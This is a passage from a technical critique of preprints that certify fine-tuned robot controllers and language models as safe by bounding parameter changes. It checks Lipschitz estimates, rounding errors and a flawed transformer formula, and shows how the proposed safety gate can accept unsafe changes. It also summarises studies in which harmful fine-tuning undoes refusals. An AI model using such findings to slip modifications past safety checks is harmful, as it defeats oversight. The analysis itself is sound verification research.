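Continuity alone is not enough, as a puck hitting a round post shows. Let the post have radius 1, and treat the puck as a point travelling along a line that passes at a distance b from the post's centre. If b is 1 or more, the puck misses. Otherwise it bounces off like light off a mirror and turns through an angle of 2·arccos(b). The turn is 1.6 degrees at b = 0.9999 and 0.16 degrees at b = 0.999999 (own arithmetic). The overlap, 1 − b, is a hundred times smaller in the second case but the turn is only ten times smaller, so the turn per unit of overlap is ten times larger.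 This ratio grows without limit as b approaches 1. The puck's final direction therefore varies continuously with b but has no finite Lipschitz constant around b = 1, where the puck grazes the post.

Physics simulators often soften contact by treating surfaces as very stiff springs. This can make L finite, but L is still large and increases with the stiffness of the springs.

Scrivens tested the ball on one simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, whose feet strike the ground with every stride. Its safety score is the average reward over ten episodes, so reward lost to a stumble in one episode lowers the score by only a tenth as much. The Lipschitz constant, 531, is 2.5 times the steepest slope among trial perturbations. Slopes measured on a finite sample give only a lower bound on the true constant, as *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) explains for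 changes to inputs, and the sample can easily miss a narrow steep zone around a change of footing. All 50 controllers that Scrivens drew at random from the ball were safe, but this is an even weaker test than the 200 draws for the first robot controller.

In another experiment, Scrivens added two circular forbidden zones to the workspace of a simulated arm. In one of five runs, the gate accepted six controllers that the oracle found unsafe. This cannot happen if the proof's assumptions hold, so at least one of them must have failed in that run. The most likely one is the value of L, which was again estimated from samples.

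The proof also compares two runs of the same scenario, so any randomness must be identical in both. Scrivens ensures this by fixing the random seeds. Wind and sensor noise never repeat exactly, so a certificate for a physical robot would have to subtract their largest possible effect from the margin.

### Scenarios outside the tested set

The ball certifies infinitely many networks but only a finite list of scenarios, which for the first robot controller consists of 100 pairs of start and target positions. It gives no information about a 101st pair. A second Lipschitz bound, this time in the scenario, can fill the gaps. Let K limit how fast the verified network's distance from the obstacles changes as the scenario changes, and let ρ be the distance from a new scenario to the nearest tested one. In the new scenario, the verified network keeps a margin of at least m − Kρ, and a modified network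 keeps at least

m − Kρ − L‖θ − θ0‖.

The radius that covers the gaps as well is therefore (m − Kρ)/L, provided that L also holds in the new scenarios.

Covering the gaps between tested scenarios would take many more tests. A scenario is four numbers, two for the start and two for the target, each between −10 and 10. K can't be below 1, because moving the start by one unit moves the first point of the path by one unit. With a margin of 0.326, every scenario would therefore have to be within 0.326 of a tested one, and a regular grid that fine has about 14 million points. Running them at Scrivens's simulation speed would take four and a half days, and the scenarios farthest from a tested one would have no margin left for changing the network (own arithmetic). Even then, the claim could not cover the whole square, because some starting positions are inside an obstacle or right beside one.

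The simulator also leaves gaps in time, because it computes positions only every 0.02 seconds, while the margin is defined over every moment. Starting from rest at full force in both directions, the robot can reach about 12 units per second within four seconds, so between steps it is never more than about 0.12 units from a computed position (own arithmetic). That distance is smaller than a margin of 0.326 but would exceed a margin of 0.05.

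Developers often want a different kind of claim, about scenarios drawn at random from some distribution, which requires a statistical bound. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality for scores that lie between fixed limits. With confidence 1 − β, the true failure rate exceeds the rate measured on N random scenarios by at most √(ln(1/β)/(2N)). If 100 scenarios produce no failures, the true rate is at most 12% with 95% confidence, and an exact calculation lowers that limit to 3%. For ten scenarios without a failure, the limits are 39% and 26% (own arithmetic). Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also use Chebyshev's inequality, which requires only a finite variance but gives a looser bound.

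The bound holds only if the scenarios are drawn independently of the choices they are used to test. Scrivens picked the robot controller as the best of 5,000 on the operating domain, so the scenarios used to pick it can't also serve as a random sample. To make a claim about every network in the ball at once, one would fix r first, then draw fresh scenarios and count each as passed only if the verified network's margin in it exceeds L·r.

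Scrivens defends the restriction to D as standard practice in formal methods, citing safety standards for aircraft software and road vehicles, and adds that a learned gate is just as tied to the distribution it was trained on. However, a statistical guarantee for a distribution extends, with some chance of error, to new scenarios from it, while a guarantee over a finite D is certain but covers only the scenarios listed in D.

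### Rounded numbers

Computers store most numbers to a fixed number of binary digits and round after nearly every operation. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that a network run this way is not a Lipschitz function, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. A certificate that assumes exact arithmetic can therefore be false. Murray's work and the certifier it tests concern changes to a classifier's input, but the same problem arises with changes to the parameters.

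Rounding errors can make certificates of this kind false, even though the certificates usually leave a margin by overestimating how sensitive a network is. Murray searched for false certificates in three image classifiers that use 32-bit numbers. For each classifier, the search found 30 certified images whose class changed within the certified radius, but only at radii between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the radii used in practice, between 0.141 and 0.3, it found no false certificate for any unaltered test image.

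Murray then deliberately altered the classifiers. Adding a million to every output of the last hidden layer, and subtracting its effect in the output layer, leaves the result practically unchanged in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, rounding errors grow in proportion to the intermediate values and remain after the subtraction. The altered classifier of handwritten digits was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. Murray found misclassified neighbours for 24 of them. Similar changes to the other two classifiers produced 204 and 370 false certificates.

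A larger L doesn't help against errors that persist at zero distance. Murray's corrected test keeps the L of the exact network and subtracts two further terms, so that it certifies an input only if

margin − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

Here ε is the size of the allowed change, E₁ bounds the rounding error at the original input, and E₂ bounds it at every input within ε. The proof compares the rounded network with the exact one at the changed input, uses L to bound the exact network's change between the two inputs, and then compares the exact network with the rounded one at the original input, so it counts rounding error twice. The test rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted and still takes milliseconds per image. With 16-bit numbers, the error terms grew too large for certification.

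The program that computes the certificate can be wrong as well. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, wrote a certifier with a machine-checked proof that its code does what it should. In an earlier certifier by Leino and co-workers, they found three faults:

- A bug produced far too small a Lipschitz constant for networks with very small weights. Tobler and colleagues triggered it by repeatedly halving the weights of one layer and doubling those of the next, which leaves a ReLU network's output unchanged. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of test images were both correctly classified and robust, but the researchers found misclassified neighbours for 8,682 of the 10,000.
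- The certifier approved any output in which all classes had the same score, whatever the size of the allowed change, although such a tie has no margin at all.
- Rounding gave networks with tiny weights a Lipschitz constant of exactly zero, which certifies everything.

They also rejected power iteration, a common way to estimate how much a layer can amplify a change, because it does not guarantee an upper bound.

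For a parameter-space ball, Murray's reasoning suggests a radius of (m − E₁ − E₂)/L, where E₂ must cover the rounding errors of every network in the ball. Murray's theory doesn't yet provide E₁ or E₂ for the robot controller, because it requires response functions that computers evaluate without rounding, such as ReLU, and the controller uses tanh. This omission is unlikely to matter in the robot simulations, because the margin is 0.326 and NumPy, the software Scrivens used, uses about 16 significant decimal digits by default.

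Rounding the parameters themselves is simpler to handle because it is another modification, so one can measure the rounded network's distance from θ0 and apply the usual test. That distance can be large. The bfloat16 format, common in language models, keeps only 8 significant binary digits, so weights between 0.5 and 1 are 0.0039 apart. If all 240 of the robot controller's parameters were in that range, rounding them would typically move the controller by 0.017, more than twice the radius of its ball (own arithmetic).

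Scrivens lists quantised parameters, which can take only a limited set of values, among the cases to which the results do not apply. That exclusion matters for the theorem about learned gates because it needs continuous distributions, but the ball's proof covers every point in the ball, including those with quantised values. In the largest experiment, however, Scrivens compressed the frozen weights of a language model to 4 bits each and trained only a small set of added parameters, so the certificate applies to those parameters together with the compressed model. Attaching them to the uncompressed model creates a different network, and the norm test would not detect the change because it measures only the added parameters.

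## Deriving the Lipschitz constant from the weights

An analytical bound is a Lipschitz constant derived from a network's weights and the equations of the system it runs in. It covers every direction in parameter space, not just those tested with trial perturbations. The drawback is that the derivation has to assume the worst case at every stage of the computation, and these worst cases multiply.

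The smallest valid constant is usually too hard to compute. A ReLU network's output is given by a different formula for each combination of active units, and the steepest slope may occur in any of them. With 100 hidden units there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Finding the smallest constant exactly is NP-hard even for changes to the input of a network with one hidden layer, so analytical methods are designed to give an upper bound that isn't too loose.

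### How a change spreads from layer to layer

A layer without biases multiplies its input vector x by a matrix W. The *spectral norm* of W is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. If a modification adds a matrix U to W, the layer's output changes by Ux, whose length is at most the spectral norm of U times the length of x. The next layer's output changes both because the layer receives a different vector and because its own weights have changed.

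Let the network have K layers with spectral norms w₁, …, w_K, and let the changes to them have spectral norms u₁, …, u_K. No input is longer than B. Between layers, ReLU never moves two numbers further apart and leaves zero at zero, so it can't make any of these quantities larger. If Δᵢ is the largest possible difference between the two networks after layer i, then

Δᵢ₊₁ ≤ (wᵢ₊₁ + uᵢ₊₁)·Δᵢ + uᵢ₊₁·B·w₁w₂⋯wᵢ.

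The first term is the altered layer acting on the difference it receives. The second is the alteration acting on the original signal, whose length is at most B·w₁w₂⋯wᵢ. Starting from Δ₀ = 0 and working through all the layers gives

Δ_K ≤ B·[(w₁ + u₁)(w₂ + u₂)⋯(w_K + u_K) − w₁w₂⋯w_K].

A simpler version comes from Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*. They require each uᵢ to be at most wᵢ/K. The factors 1 + uᵢ/wᵢ then multiply to at most e, about 2.718, and

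Δ_K ≤ e·B·(w₁w₂⋯w_K)·(u₁/w₁ + u₂/w₂ + … + u_K/w_K).

This lemma comes from work on how well a trained classifier does on new data, but it bounds the same quantity a ball verifier has to bound. The limit on each uᵢ serves as the trial radius R, because the constant is valid only for changes within that limit.

The lemma covers ReLU networks without biases. Giving every layer an extra unit that always outputs 1 allows for biases, but may raise the spectral norms. The derivation also works for tanh, which has the two properties of ReLU that the derivation uses. GELU, a response function common in language models, has a slope of up to about 1.13 according to Luo and colleagues, so every GELU layer adds a factor of that size.

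Suppose every layer has spectral norm 2, inputs have length 1, and the output may change by at most 0.5, which for a classifier corresponds to a margin of about 0.71. The lemma then requires e·2^(K−1)·(u₁ + … + u_K) to be at most 0.5. The ball verifier measures the ordinary length of the whole change, ‖u‖. Since u₁ + … + u_K is at most √K·‖u‖, L = e·2^(K−1)·√K. The table gives the results, calculated for this report.

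| Layers | Total change allowed by the lemma | Total allowed by the product formula | Ball radius from the lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.046 | 0.12 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 0.00036 | 0.00098 | 0.00011 |

"Total" here means the sum of the layers' spectral norms. Seven extra layers reduce it by a factor of 128, and the simpler formula reduces it by a further factor of nearly e.

Some networks really are this sensitive, so the exponential growth isn't just a weakness of the proof. If each layer has a single unit with weight 2, an input of 1 produces an output of 8 after three layers and 1,024 after ten. Raising each of the ten weights by 0.0001 increases the output by 0.51. In an ordinary network, the direction that one layer stretches most is seldom the one that the next layer stretches most, so the true slope is lower than a bound based only on the norms.

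Measuring a weight change by its ordinary length (the Frobenius norm) loosens the bound further. A random change to a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has a spectral norm of only about a fifth of its length, but the bound has to cover the worst case, in which the two are equal.

Developers can also design a network to keep its constant small. Neyshabur and colleagues note that spectral norms close to 1 avoid the exponential dependence on depth. If all the norms in the example were 1, the lemma would allow a total change of 0.18 at any depth, provided no layer exceeded its own limit of 1/K. Luo and colleagues describe ways to keep a weight matrix at spectral norm 1, such as the Cayley transform, which turns a suitable matrix into one that preserves lengths. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) uses the product of the squared spectral norms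 to measure a network's sensitivity to its input. Small norms therefore help with both kinds of certificate, although the two constants differ.

Rebalancing the layers of an existing ReLU network does not change its outputs, because the rescaling described earlier also works on whole layers. The product of the norms stays the same, but the Euclidean constant is smallest when all the layers have equal norms. Whoever draws the ball should therefore balance the verified network first and start any further training from the balanced version.

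### Following paths instead of layers

Balancing whole layers still leaves individual units out of balance. A bound that ignores such rescaling altogether comes from Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*. They consider every path from an input to an output and multiply the weights along it. (With biases, there are also paths that begin at a hidden unit.) The list of all these products is Φ(θ). If no parameter changes sign between θ and θ', then for every input x

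‖f_θ(x) − f_θ'(x)‖₁ ≤ max(‖x‖∞, 1)·‖Φ(θ) − Φ(θ')‖₁.

Here ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values and ‖x‖∞ is the largest absolute value in x.

A single ReLU unit with incoming weight w and outgoing weight a has one path, whose product is a·w. The two equivalent settings from the earlier example, w = 1, a = 1 and w = 10, a = 0.1, both have a path product of 1, so the distance between them is zero. Raising w by 10% changes the product by 0.1 in either case, and for inputs between 0 and 1 the output changes by at most 0.1. The Euclidean bound was seven times as large for the second setting as for the first.

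The condition on signs is necessary. If w and a are both 1, the unit passes positive inputs on. Changing both to −1 keeps the path product at 1 but makes the unit output zero for every positive input, so the path distance is zero although the networks behave differently. Gonon and colleagues argue that pruning, rounding and small enough training steps don't flip signs. If a few parameters do change sign, one can set those parameters to zero to get a third network, bound its difference from θ and from θ' separately, and add the two bounds.

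The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, so there are too many to list, but Gonon and colleagues can add up the absolute path products in a single run of the network. This takes about 15 milliseconds for ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier. Subtracting the sums for two networks gives the exact path distance if every path product shrinks in absolute value or stays the same, as it does when developers delete weights or round them all towards zero. A training step usually raises some weights and lowers others, so the subtraction gives only a lower bound on the distance, which is useless for a certificate.

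Gonon and colleagues also prove an upper bound for the general case, with a factor that grows with the square of the network's width. If no parameter changes sign, another upper bound follows directly from the definition. It is the difference between the path sums of two networks, one built from the larger absolute value of each parameter and the other from the smaller. In absolute value, each path's products in the original and modified networks lie between its products in these two, so the difference is at least as large as the quantity it bounds (own derivation).

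The theorem covers convolutions, pooling and skip connections, which earlier parameter-space bounds left out. The only major operation it doesn't cover is attention, the central component of language models.

*Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm* (2024) chooses the measure of distance so that L is 1, rather than fixing the measure and then calculating L. Each component of the network has its own norm and a number called its sensitivity. A component is "well-normed" if a change to its weights changes its output by at most the norm of that change, and a change to its input changes its output by at most the sensitivity times the size of that change. Rules for combining components then give a norm for the whole network. With L = 1, the ball radius in that norm would equal the margin.

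This doesn't make deep networks less sensitive, since the amplification is now part of the norm. It also works only if the weights stay within a limited set. A linear layer amplifies its input more as its weights grow, so no fixed bound on sensitivity can hold for all weights.

### Controllers in a feedback loop

The inputs to a controller that steers a robot depend on the controller's earlier actions. In Scrivens's obstacle course, the controller acts 200 times per run, so a run resembles a network of 200 layers that all share the same weights. If each step can enlarge a difference between two runs by 1%, the difference can grow sevenfold by the end. At 5%, it can grow 17,000-fold (own arithmetic).

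*Gronwall's inequality* is the standard tool for such systems in continuous time. Let g(t) be the gap between the original and the modified run at time t, with g(0) = 0. Suppose that the gap grows at a rate of at most a·g + c·‖Δθ‖, where a measures how strongly the gap feeds on itself and c how strongly the parameter change Δθ pushes the runs apart. Then

g(T) ≤ c·‖Δθ‖·(e^(aT) − 1)/a ≤ c·‖Δθ‖·T·e^(aT).

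Scrivens uses the second form, where a is the spectral norm of the weights among the hidden units and c is the spectral norm of the output weights. For the controller with 240 parameters, this gives L = 3,227, which Scrivens describes as 378 times higher than necessary. With a margin of 0.326, the ball would have a radius of 0.0001.

The bound is so high partly because Gronwall's inequality assumes that every influence pushes the runs apart. One example is a system with a single state x that starts at zero and follows dx/dt = −x + θ. The term −x pulls the state back, so changing θ by 1 moves x by only 0.99 after five seconds. The inequality uses the size of that term but not its sign, so it gives a bound of 147 (own arithmetic).

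The *forward-sensitivity equation* keeps the signs. For each parameter θⱼ, it tracks Sⱼ(t), the rate at which the state at time t changes as θⱼ changes:

dSⱼ/dt = A(t)·Sⱼ + eⱼ(t).

The matrix A(t) describes how a small displacement from the original run's state at time t affects further movement, and the vector eⱼ(t) is the direct effect of the parameter. In the example, A = −1 and eⱼ = 1, so the solution is S(t) = 1 − e^(−t), which is exactly right. Solving the equation for all the parameters alongside the original run gives the slope in every direction of parameter space. For the robot controller, Scrivens obtains L = 112 this way, which would make the radius 0.0029.

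Scrivens repeated the calculation for controllers with 6 to 128 hidden units. The table compares the results with estimates from trial perturbations, which include a safety factor of 2.5.

| Parameters d | Margin | L from sensitivity | Radius | L from trials | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 0.481 | 53.6 | 0.0090 | 7.64 | 0.063 |
| 240 | 0.292 | 141.1 | 0.0021 | 11.16 | 0.026 |
| 768 | 0.477 | 560.3 | 0.00085 | 9.32 | 0.051 |
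| 2,688 | 0.316 | 1,849 | 0.00017 | 9.12 | 0.035 |
| 5,760 | 0.381 | 2,223 | 0.00017 | 7.19 | 0.053 |
| 9,984 | 0.340 | 4,221 | 0.00008 | 6.04 | 0.056 |
| 17,408 | 0.203 | 6,533 | 0.00003 | 8.50 | 0.024 |

For 240 parameters, the table lists 141.1 rather than 112, and the margin also differs, so the two values probably come from different controllers of the same size. From the smallest controller to the largest, the sensitivity bound grows by a factor of 122, roughly as d^0.9, while the trial estimates hardly change.

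Scrivens's summary table lists zero false acceptances alongside the σ values described earlier, which fall as d^−0.54. Those σ values come from the trial radii, but the unconditional guarantee requires the analytical radii. With the analytical radii, σ would have to fall roughly as d^−1.56 (own arithmetic), and for the largest controller it would be 0.00000024 instead of 0.00018. The smaller value is only four times the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1. At the σ Scrivens lists, a typical change is about 770 times as long as the analytical radius, so a gate using the analytical bound would reject practically everything.

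### Is the guarantee unconditional?

Scrivens calls the absence of false acceptances "unconditional" up to 17,408 parameters because the Lipschitz constants come from analytical bounds. The claim applies only to the simulated robot in the obstacle course. For the MuJoCo bodies, whose controllers have 496 to 1,824 parameters, Scrivens estimated L from trials. Even for the obstacle course, neither bound proves the claim as printed.

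The Gronwall formula limits the change in the controller's output, but the soundness proof requires a limit on the change in the robot's path. The robot has a mass of 1 and a damping of 0.5, so a constant difference of 1 in the force moves it by about 4.5 units over four seconds (own arithmetic). The new position then changes what the controller observes, which changes the force again. The formula includes neither the robot's physics nor the controller's input weights.

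It also fails as a bound on the controller's output. The formula multiplies everything by the norm of the output weights, so if those weights are all zero, it gives L = 0 and implies that no modification can have any effect. But modifying the output weights makes the controller start pushing the robot. A correct bound needs additional terms for changes to the output weights, for the time constants and for the size of the observations.

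The sensitivity equation gives only the slope at θ0, and feedback can make the slope change quickly across the ball. Suppose a state starts at 1 and follows dx/dt = w·x for four seconds, so that it ends at e^(4w). The verified setting is w = 0, where the state ends at 1, and a final state of 2 or more is a violation. The slope at w = 0 is 4 and the margin is 1, so using this slope as the Lipschitz constant would give a radius of 0.25. But at w = 0.24, which is inside this ball, the state ends at about 2.6.

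Bounding the second derivative as well can repair the argument. If the slope at the centre is S and the second derivative is at most M within a trial radius R, then L = S + M·R/2 is valid for comparing the centre with any point within R. In the example, R = 0.15 gives L = 6.2 and a certified radius of 0.15, while the true distance to the nearest violation is 0.173 (own arithmetic). For the robot, someone would have to derive M for the controller and the physics together. Because the balls are so small, a modest allowance for curvature might be enough.

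Scrivens calls the bound of 112 "13× conservative", but the true Lipschitz constant is unknown, so the factor of 13 can only compare the bound with slopes seen in trials. In 240 dimensions, even the best of 250 random steps typically goes only about a fifth of its length along the steepest direction (own arithmetic). Part of the factor may therefore come from trials that missed the steepest slopes, rather than from slack in the bound.

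Scrivens tested four controllers without feedback among their units, with 130 to 4,610 parameters, and reports an analytical constant of 45.7 for each. A bound calculated from the weights would normally differ between networks with different weights. The appendix describes the value as constant across sizes but gives no formula.

### Why attention is harder to bound

Language models use a transformer architecture, which represents a text as a list of vectors, one for each token. In an attention layer, three weight matrices turn every token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The layer takes the dot product of one token's query and another token's key to get a score, divides it by the square root of the key's dimension d_k, and uses softmax to convert the scores into attention weights. Each token's output is the average of all the values, weighted by its attention weights.

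Ordinary dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant for its input, a result that Luo and colleagues take from a 2021 paper by Kim and co-workers. This is because queries and keys both grow with the input, so the scores grow with its square. For example, suppose the tokens are the numbers 0, a and −a, and all three weight matrices are 1. As the first token moves away from 0, its output changes at a rate of (1 + 2a²)/3. The rate is 1 for a = 1, 67 for a = 10 and 6,667 for a = 100 (own arithmetic), so no constant bounds it for all inputs.

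Local bounds do exist for inputs of limited size. Luo and colleagues list three recent ones:

- Hu and co-workers (2024) give a bound that contains the factor n(n + 1), where n is the number of tokens. For a text of 1,000 tokens, this factor alone is about a million.
- Castin and co-workers (2024) give a bound that, for inputs of a given size, grows only about as fast as √n, which is about 32 for 1,000 tokens.
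- Yudin and co-workers (2025) take into account how evenly each token spreads its attention. If a token divides its attention equally between two others, the relevant part of their bound is 0.5, but if 99% goes to one of them, it falls to 0.02 (own arithmetic).

All three concern changes to the input rather than to the weights. A parameter-space certificate also needs them, because changing a weight in an early layer changes the input to later layers. Most transformers avoid the problem of unlimited inputs by using LayerNorm, which shifts and rescales each token's vector to a standard spread and so limits the size of the vectors entering attention. But the query and key weight matrices still multiply each other, so a constant that covers changes to both can hold only within a limited region.

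### The proposed formula for language models

Scrivens proposes a formula for transformers in Proposition 3 of the theory paper. It covers LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a way of fine-tuning in which the original weight matrix stays frozen and training changes only two thin matrices, A and B, whose product BA is added to it. For each layer k, the formula reads

L_k ≤ (‖γ‖/√ε)·(‖W_v‖/√d_k)·√(2n),

where W_v is the value matrix, n is the number of matrices with a LoRA addition, γ contains LayerNorm's scale factors, and ε is a small number that prevents LayerNorm from dividing by zero. The gate would then accept a change if the sum of L_k·‖Δθ_k‖ over all the layers is at most the margin.

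The derivation in the appendix doesn't lead to this formula. It first bounds the effect of a LoRA change on the output of attention by

(‖W_v‖·‖W_k‖·‖LN(x)‖²/√d_k)·√2·max(‖A‖, ‖B‖)·‖Δθ‖,

where W_k is the key matrix and LN(x) is the input after LayerNorm. In the next line, ‖W_k‖, ‖LN(x)‖² and max(‖A‖, ‖B‖) have disappeared, and ‖γ‖/√ε has taken their place. That quantity bounds how sensitive LayerNorm is to its own input. It is relevant to changes that arrive from earlier layers, but a layer's own LoRA matrices come after its LayerNorm.

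These factors are too large to ignore. The formula reproduces Scrivens's tabulated constants if ‖γ‖ = 1 and ε = 0.00001, which makes ‖γ‖/√ε about 316. A model like Qwen-7B uses vectors with 3,584 entries, so with scale factors of 1, ‖LN(x)‖² is about 3,584. Leaving out A and B is also wrong, because doubling B doubles the effect of a given change to A on the product BA.

Even the longer expression is too small for changes to the query matrix. With two tokens, s and −s, and all weights equal to 1 except the query weight q, the output for the first token is s·tanh(q·s²), and its slope at q = 0 is s³. The expression in the appendix gives only s², apart from LoRA factors that multiply both sides equally. For s = 10, it is too low by a factor of ten (own arithmetic). The expression needs s³ because the scores grow with the square of the input and the values grow linearly with it.

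There is another gap in how the layers' contributions are added. The appendix correctly multiplies each layer's contribution by the input constants of all later layers, which are described there as precomputable because those layers' original weights are frozen. Proposition 3 omits these products and presents the resulting sum as a way to avoid an exponentially large product. The tabulated radii also omit them, since each equals 0.3/(K·L_k), where K is the number of layers.

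| Model | Layers K | L_k | Radius per layer | Claimed steps in ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | 2 | 259.7 | 0.00058 | 11.6 |
| Small | 6 | 165.2 | 0.00030 | 6.1 |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 142.5 | 0.00018 | 3.5 |
| Qwen-7B | 28 | 94.0 | 0.00011 | 2.3 |

The omission could be large. A transformer layer contains two blocks, attention and a feedforward network, and adds each block's output to that block's input. Luo and colleagues show that the Lipschitz constant of such a sum is at most 1 plus the constant of the added part. Qwen-7B has 54 blocks after the first layer. Even if every added part had a constant of only 0.1, the product of these bounds would be 1.1⁵⁴, about 170. If each of the 27 later layers instead contributed just the LayerNorm bound of 316, the product would exceed 10⁶⁷ (own arithmetic).

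Much of that second figure is avoidable. LayerNorm reaches a slope of 316 only when the entries of its input are almost identical. If their standard deviation is 1, the slope is about 1. A local bound could use this, but it would require a proof that the entries stay sufficiently spread out in every layer, for every scenario and every network in the ball.

Scrivens concludes that the bound is "non-vacuous" because the last column of the table shows two fine-tuning steps fitting into the ball even for Qwen-7B, but that column treats the learning rate as the length of a step. Dividing the radii by the step counts gives 0.00005, the learning rate in Scrivens's experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. The experiment used AdamW, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so early in training it moves nearly every parameter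 by about the learning rate. With 45,056 trainable parameters per layer, a step has a length of about 0.00005 × √45,056, or 0.011, in each layer, which is more than 90 times the tabulated radius (own arithmetic). Later steps may be shorter if the gradients keep changing direction, but a tenfold reduction would still leave each one about nine times too long.

For a fixed, finite set of inputs, a transformer made of smooth functions has a continuous slope in its parameters, and a continuous function is bounded on any closed ball, so the required bound exists without any special formula. Scrivens argues that Proposition 3 proves this existence at the scale of language models, leaving only the problem of computing the bound. But a gate needs an actual number that is small enough to leave a usable radius.

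The language-model experiments don't use Proposition 3 to obtain that number. For Qwen2.5-7B, Scrivens estimated a constant for each layer from trial perturbations, and the 28 estimates add up to 90.59. The constants that Proposition 3 gives for a model of this size would add up to about 2,630, even without the missing factors.

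## Estimating the Lipschitz constant by sampling

To estimate the Lipschitz constant by sampling, one runs slightly altered copies of the verified network and measures how much their behaviour changes. This method needs no equations, so it works for a physics simulator or a language model as well as for a small controller. The procedure has four steps.

1. Draw a random direction v of length 1 and choose a small distance s.
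2. Run the network θ0 + s·v on the operating domain, and divide the change in behaviour by s to get a slope.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the largest slope.
4. Multiply it by a safety factor and use the result as L.

For the robot controller with 240 parameters, Scrivens made 250 random changes at five distances and 50 changes that each altered a single parameter. The steepest slope among them was about 17.8, and multiplying it by the safety factor of 2.5 gave the L of 44.57 used earlier (own arithmetic). The safety factor was 5 for the two language models, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B. Neither preprint derives these factors from theory.

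### A lower bound where the proof needs an upper bound

The largest slope in a sample can't exceed the true Lipschitz constant, which is the smallest valid L, but it can easily be lower if the sample misses the steepest direction. Sampling therefore approaches the constant from below, while the soundness proof requires a value at or above it.

An underestimate makes the ball too large. If the estimate is half the true constant, the radius m/L is twice as long as it should be, and the gate accepts networks that the proof doesn't cover. The safety factor corrects this only if the steepest slope in the ball is at most 2.5 or 5 times the steepest one observed, and the trials can't show whether it is.

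### How much of the slope a random direction shows

The shortfall depends on the number of parameters. Suppose the safety score changes linearly near θ0, so that a change u in the parameters alters it by g·u, where g is the gradient. The steepest slope is then ‖g‖, and the slope in a random direction v is ‖g‖ times the cosine of the angle between v and g.

That cosine is usually tiny. The squares of v's d components add up to 1, so each averages 1/d. If we rotate the axes so that one points along g, the cosine is v's component on that axis, and its typical size is 1/√d. The GPT-2 experiment has 147,456 trainable parameters, so √d is 384, and the slope along a typical random direction is 1/384 of the steepest slope.

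Taking the largest of many slopes helps only a little. The cosine is nearly Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√d, and the largest of 100 absolute values is typically about 2.7 standard deviations. For GPT-2, the largest sampled slope is then about 1/140 of the steepest slope, so multiplying it by 5 still leaves the estimate 28 times too small.

The table shows the safety factor that would make up the shortfall for a linear score and 100 random directions (own arithmetic).

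| Network | Parameters d | Factor needed | Factor used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot controller | 240 | about 6 | 2.5 |
| Largest robot controller | 17,408 | 48 | 2.5 |
| One layer of Qwen2.5-7B | 45,056 | 77 | 5 |
| GPT-2 | 147,456 | 140 | 5 |

Scrivens defends the sampled constant as a falsifiable claim that "strengthens monotonically with better estimation". The largest observed slope never falls as trials accumulate, but it rises so slowly that going from 100 random directions to a million less than doubles it. Multiplying it by 5 is enough only if the slope in at least one trial is a fifth or more of the steepest slope. With 147,456 parameters, fewer than one random direction in 10¹³⁰⁰ has a slope that large (own arithmetic).

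The robot's trials do somewhat better than the table suggests, because its behaviour consists of positions at many moments in many scenarios, each with its own gradient, and every trial records the largest shift among them. But the estimates may still miss the effect of dimension, since they stay level from 84 to 17,408 parameters while the sensitivity bounds rise steeply. If each added parameter influenced the path as much as the existing ones, the steepest slope would grow as √d, or 14-fold over this range. The slope in a random direction would stay the same, so level estimates are not evidence that L stays constant as parameters are added.

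The linear approximation fails near a minimum. Training moves a network towards a minimum of its loss, where the gradient is zero. If the safety score is closely related to that loss, small steps in any direction hardly change it. At a distance s, the score has changed by about ½hs², where h is the curvature in that direction. The change per unit distance is then about ½hs, which grows with s, so trials very close to θ0 measure almost no slope.

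How much sampling misses in this case depends on how the curvature is distributed across directions. If it is the same in all directions, sampling one random direction captures all of it. If it is concentrated in a single direction, a typical random direction captures only 1/d of it, and the best of 100 captures about 1/20,000 for GPT-2 (own arithmetic). The 140-fold shortfall for a linear score is between these extremes.

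### Training does not move in random directions

This underestimate matters because the gate must check changes made by training, not just random ones. Random changes practically never follow a slope that random trials miss, but training computes the gradient of its own objective and moves along it. If a training step on GPT-2 makes an angle of 84 degrees with the steepest direction of the safety score, its slope is still a tenth of the maximum, nearly three times the sampled L including its safety factor (own arithmetic).

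Measurements on language models show a large difference between random and trained directions. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added random changes to the weights of four open models, including LLaMA2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B-instruct. They scaled each layer's change to the size of that layer's weights, then counted how many of 80 harmful requests the model failed to refuse. The count stayed level near the original weights, in a region they call a "safety basin", and rose abruptly beyond it. The models' general ability declined gradually with distance from the original weights.

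Fine-tuning on harmful examples took the models out of this basin, and earlier work had shown that ten such examples can undo a model's refusals. Random directions can still be informative. Peng and colleagues score a model by averaging its safety over three of them, and report that models with higher scores stay safer after fine-tuning. Such a score can help rank models by risk, but it doesn't bound how unsafe the worst fine-tuning run can make a model.

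Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared different directions at equal lengths. They too found basins in random directions, and the basins grew with the size of the model. They then used gradient-based optimisation to search for the most damaging direction, and the models lost all the tested abilities at the smallest distance tried along it.

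Fine-tuning fell between these two cases, and its effect depended on the data. Chen and colleagues tested three directions for Qwen2.5-7B:

- Towards its developers' own further-trained version, the model behaved much as it did in random directions.
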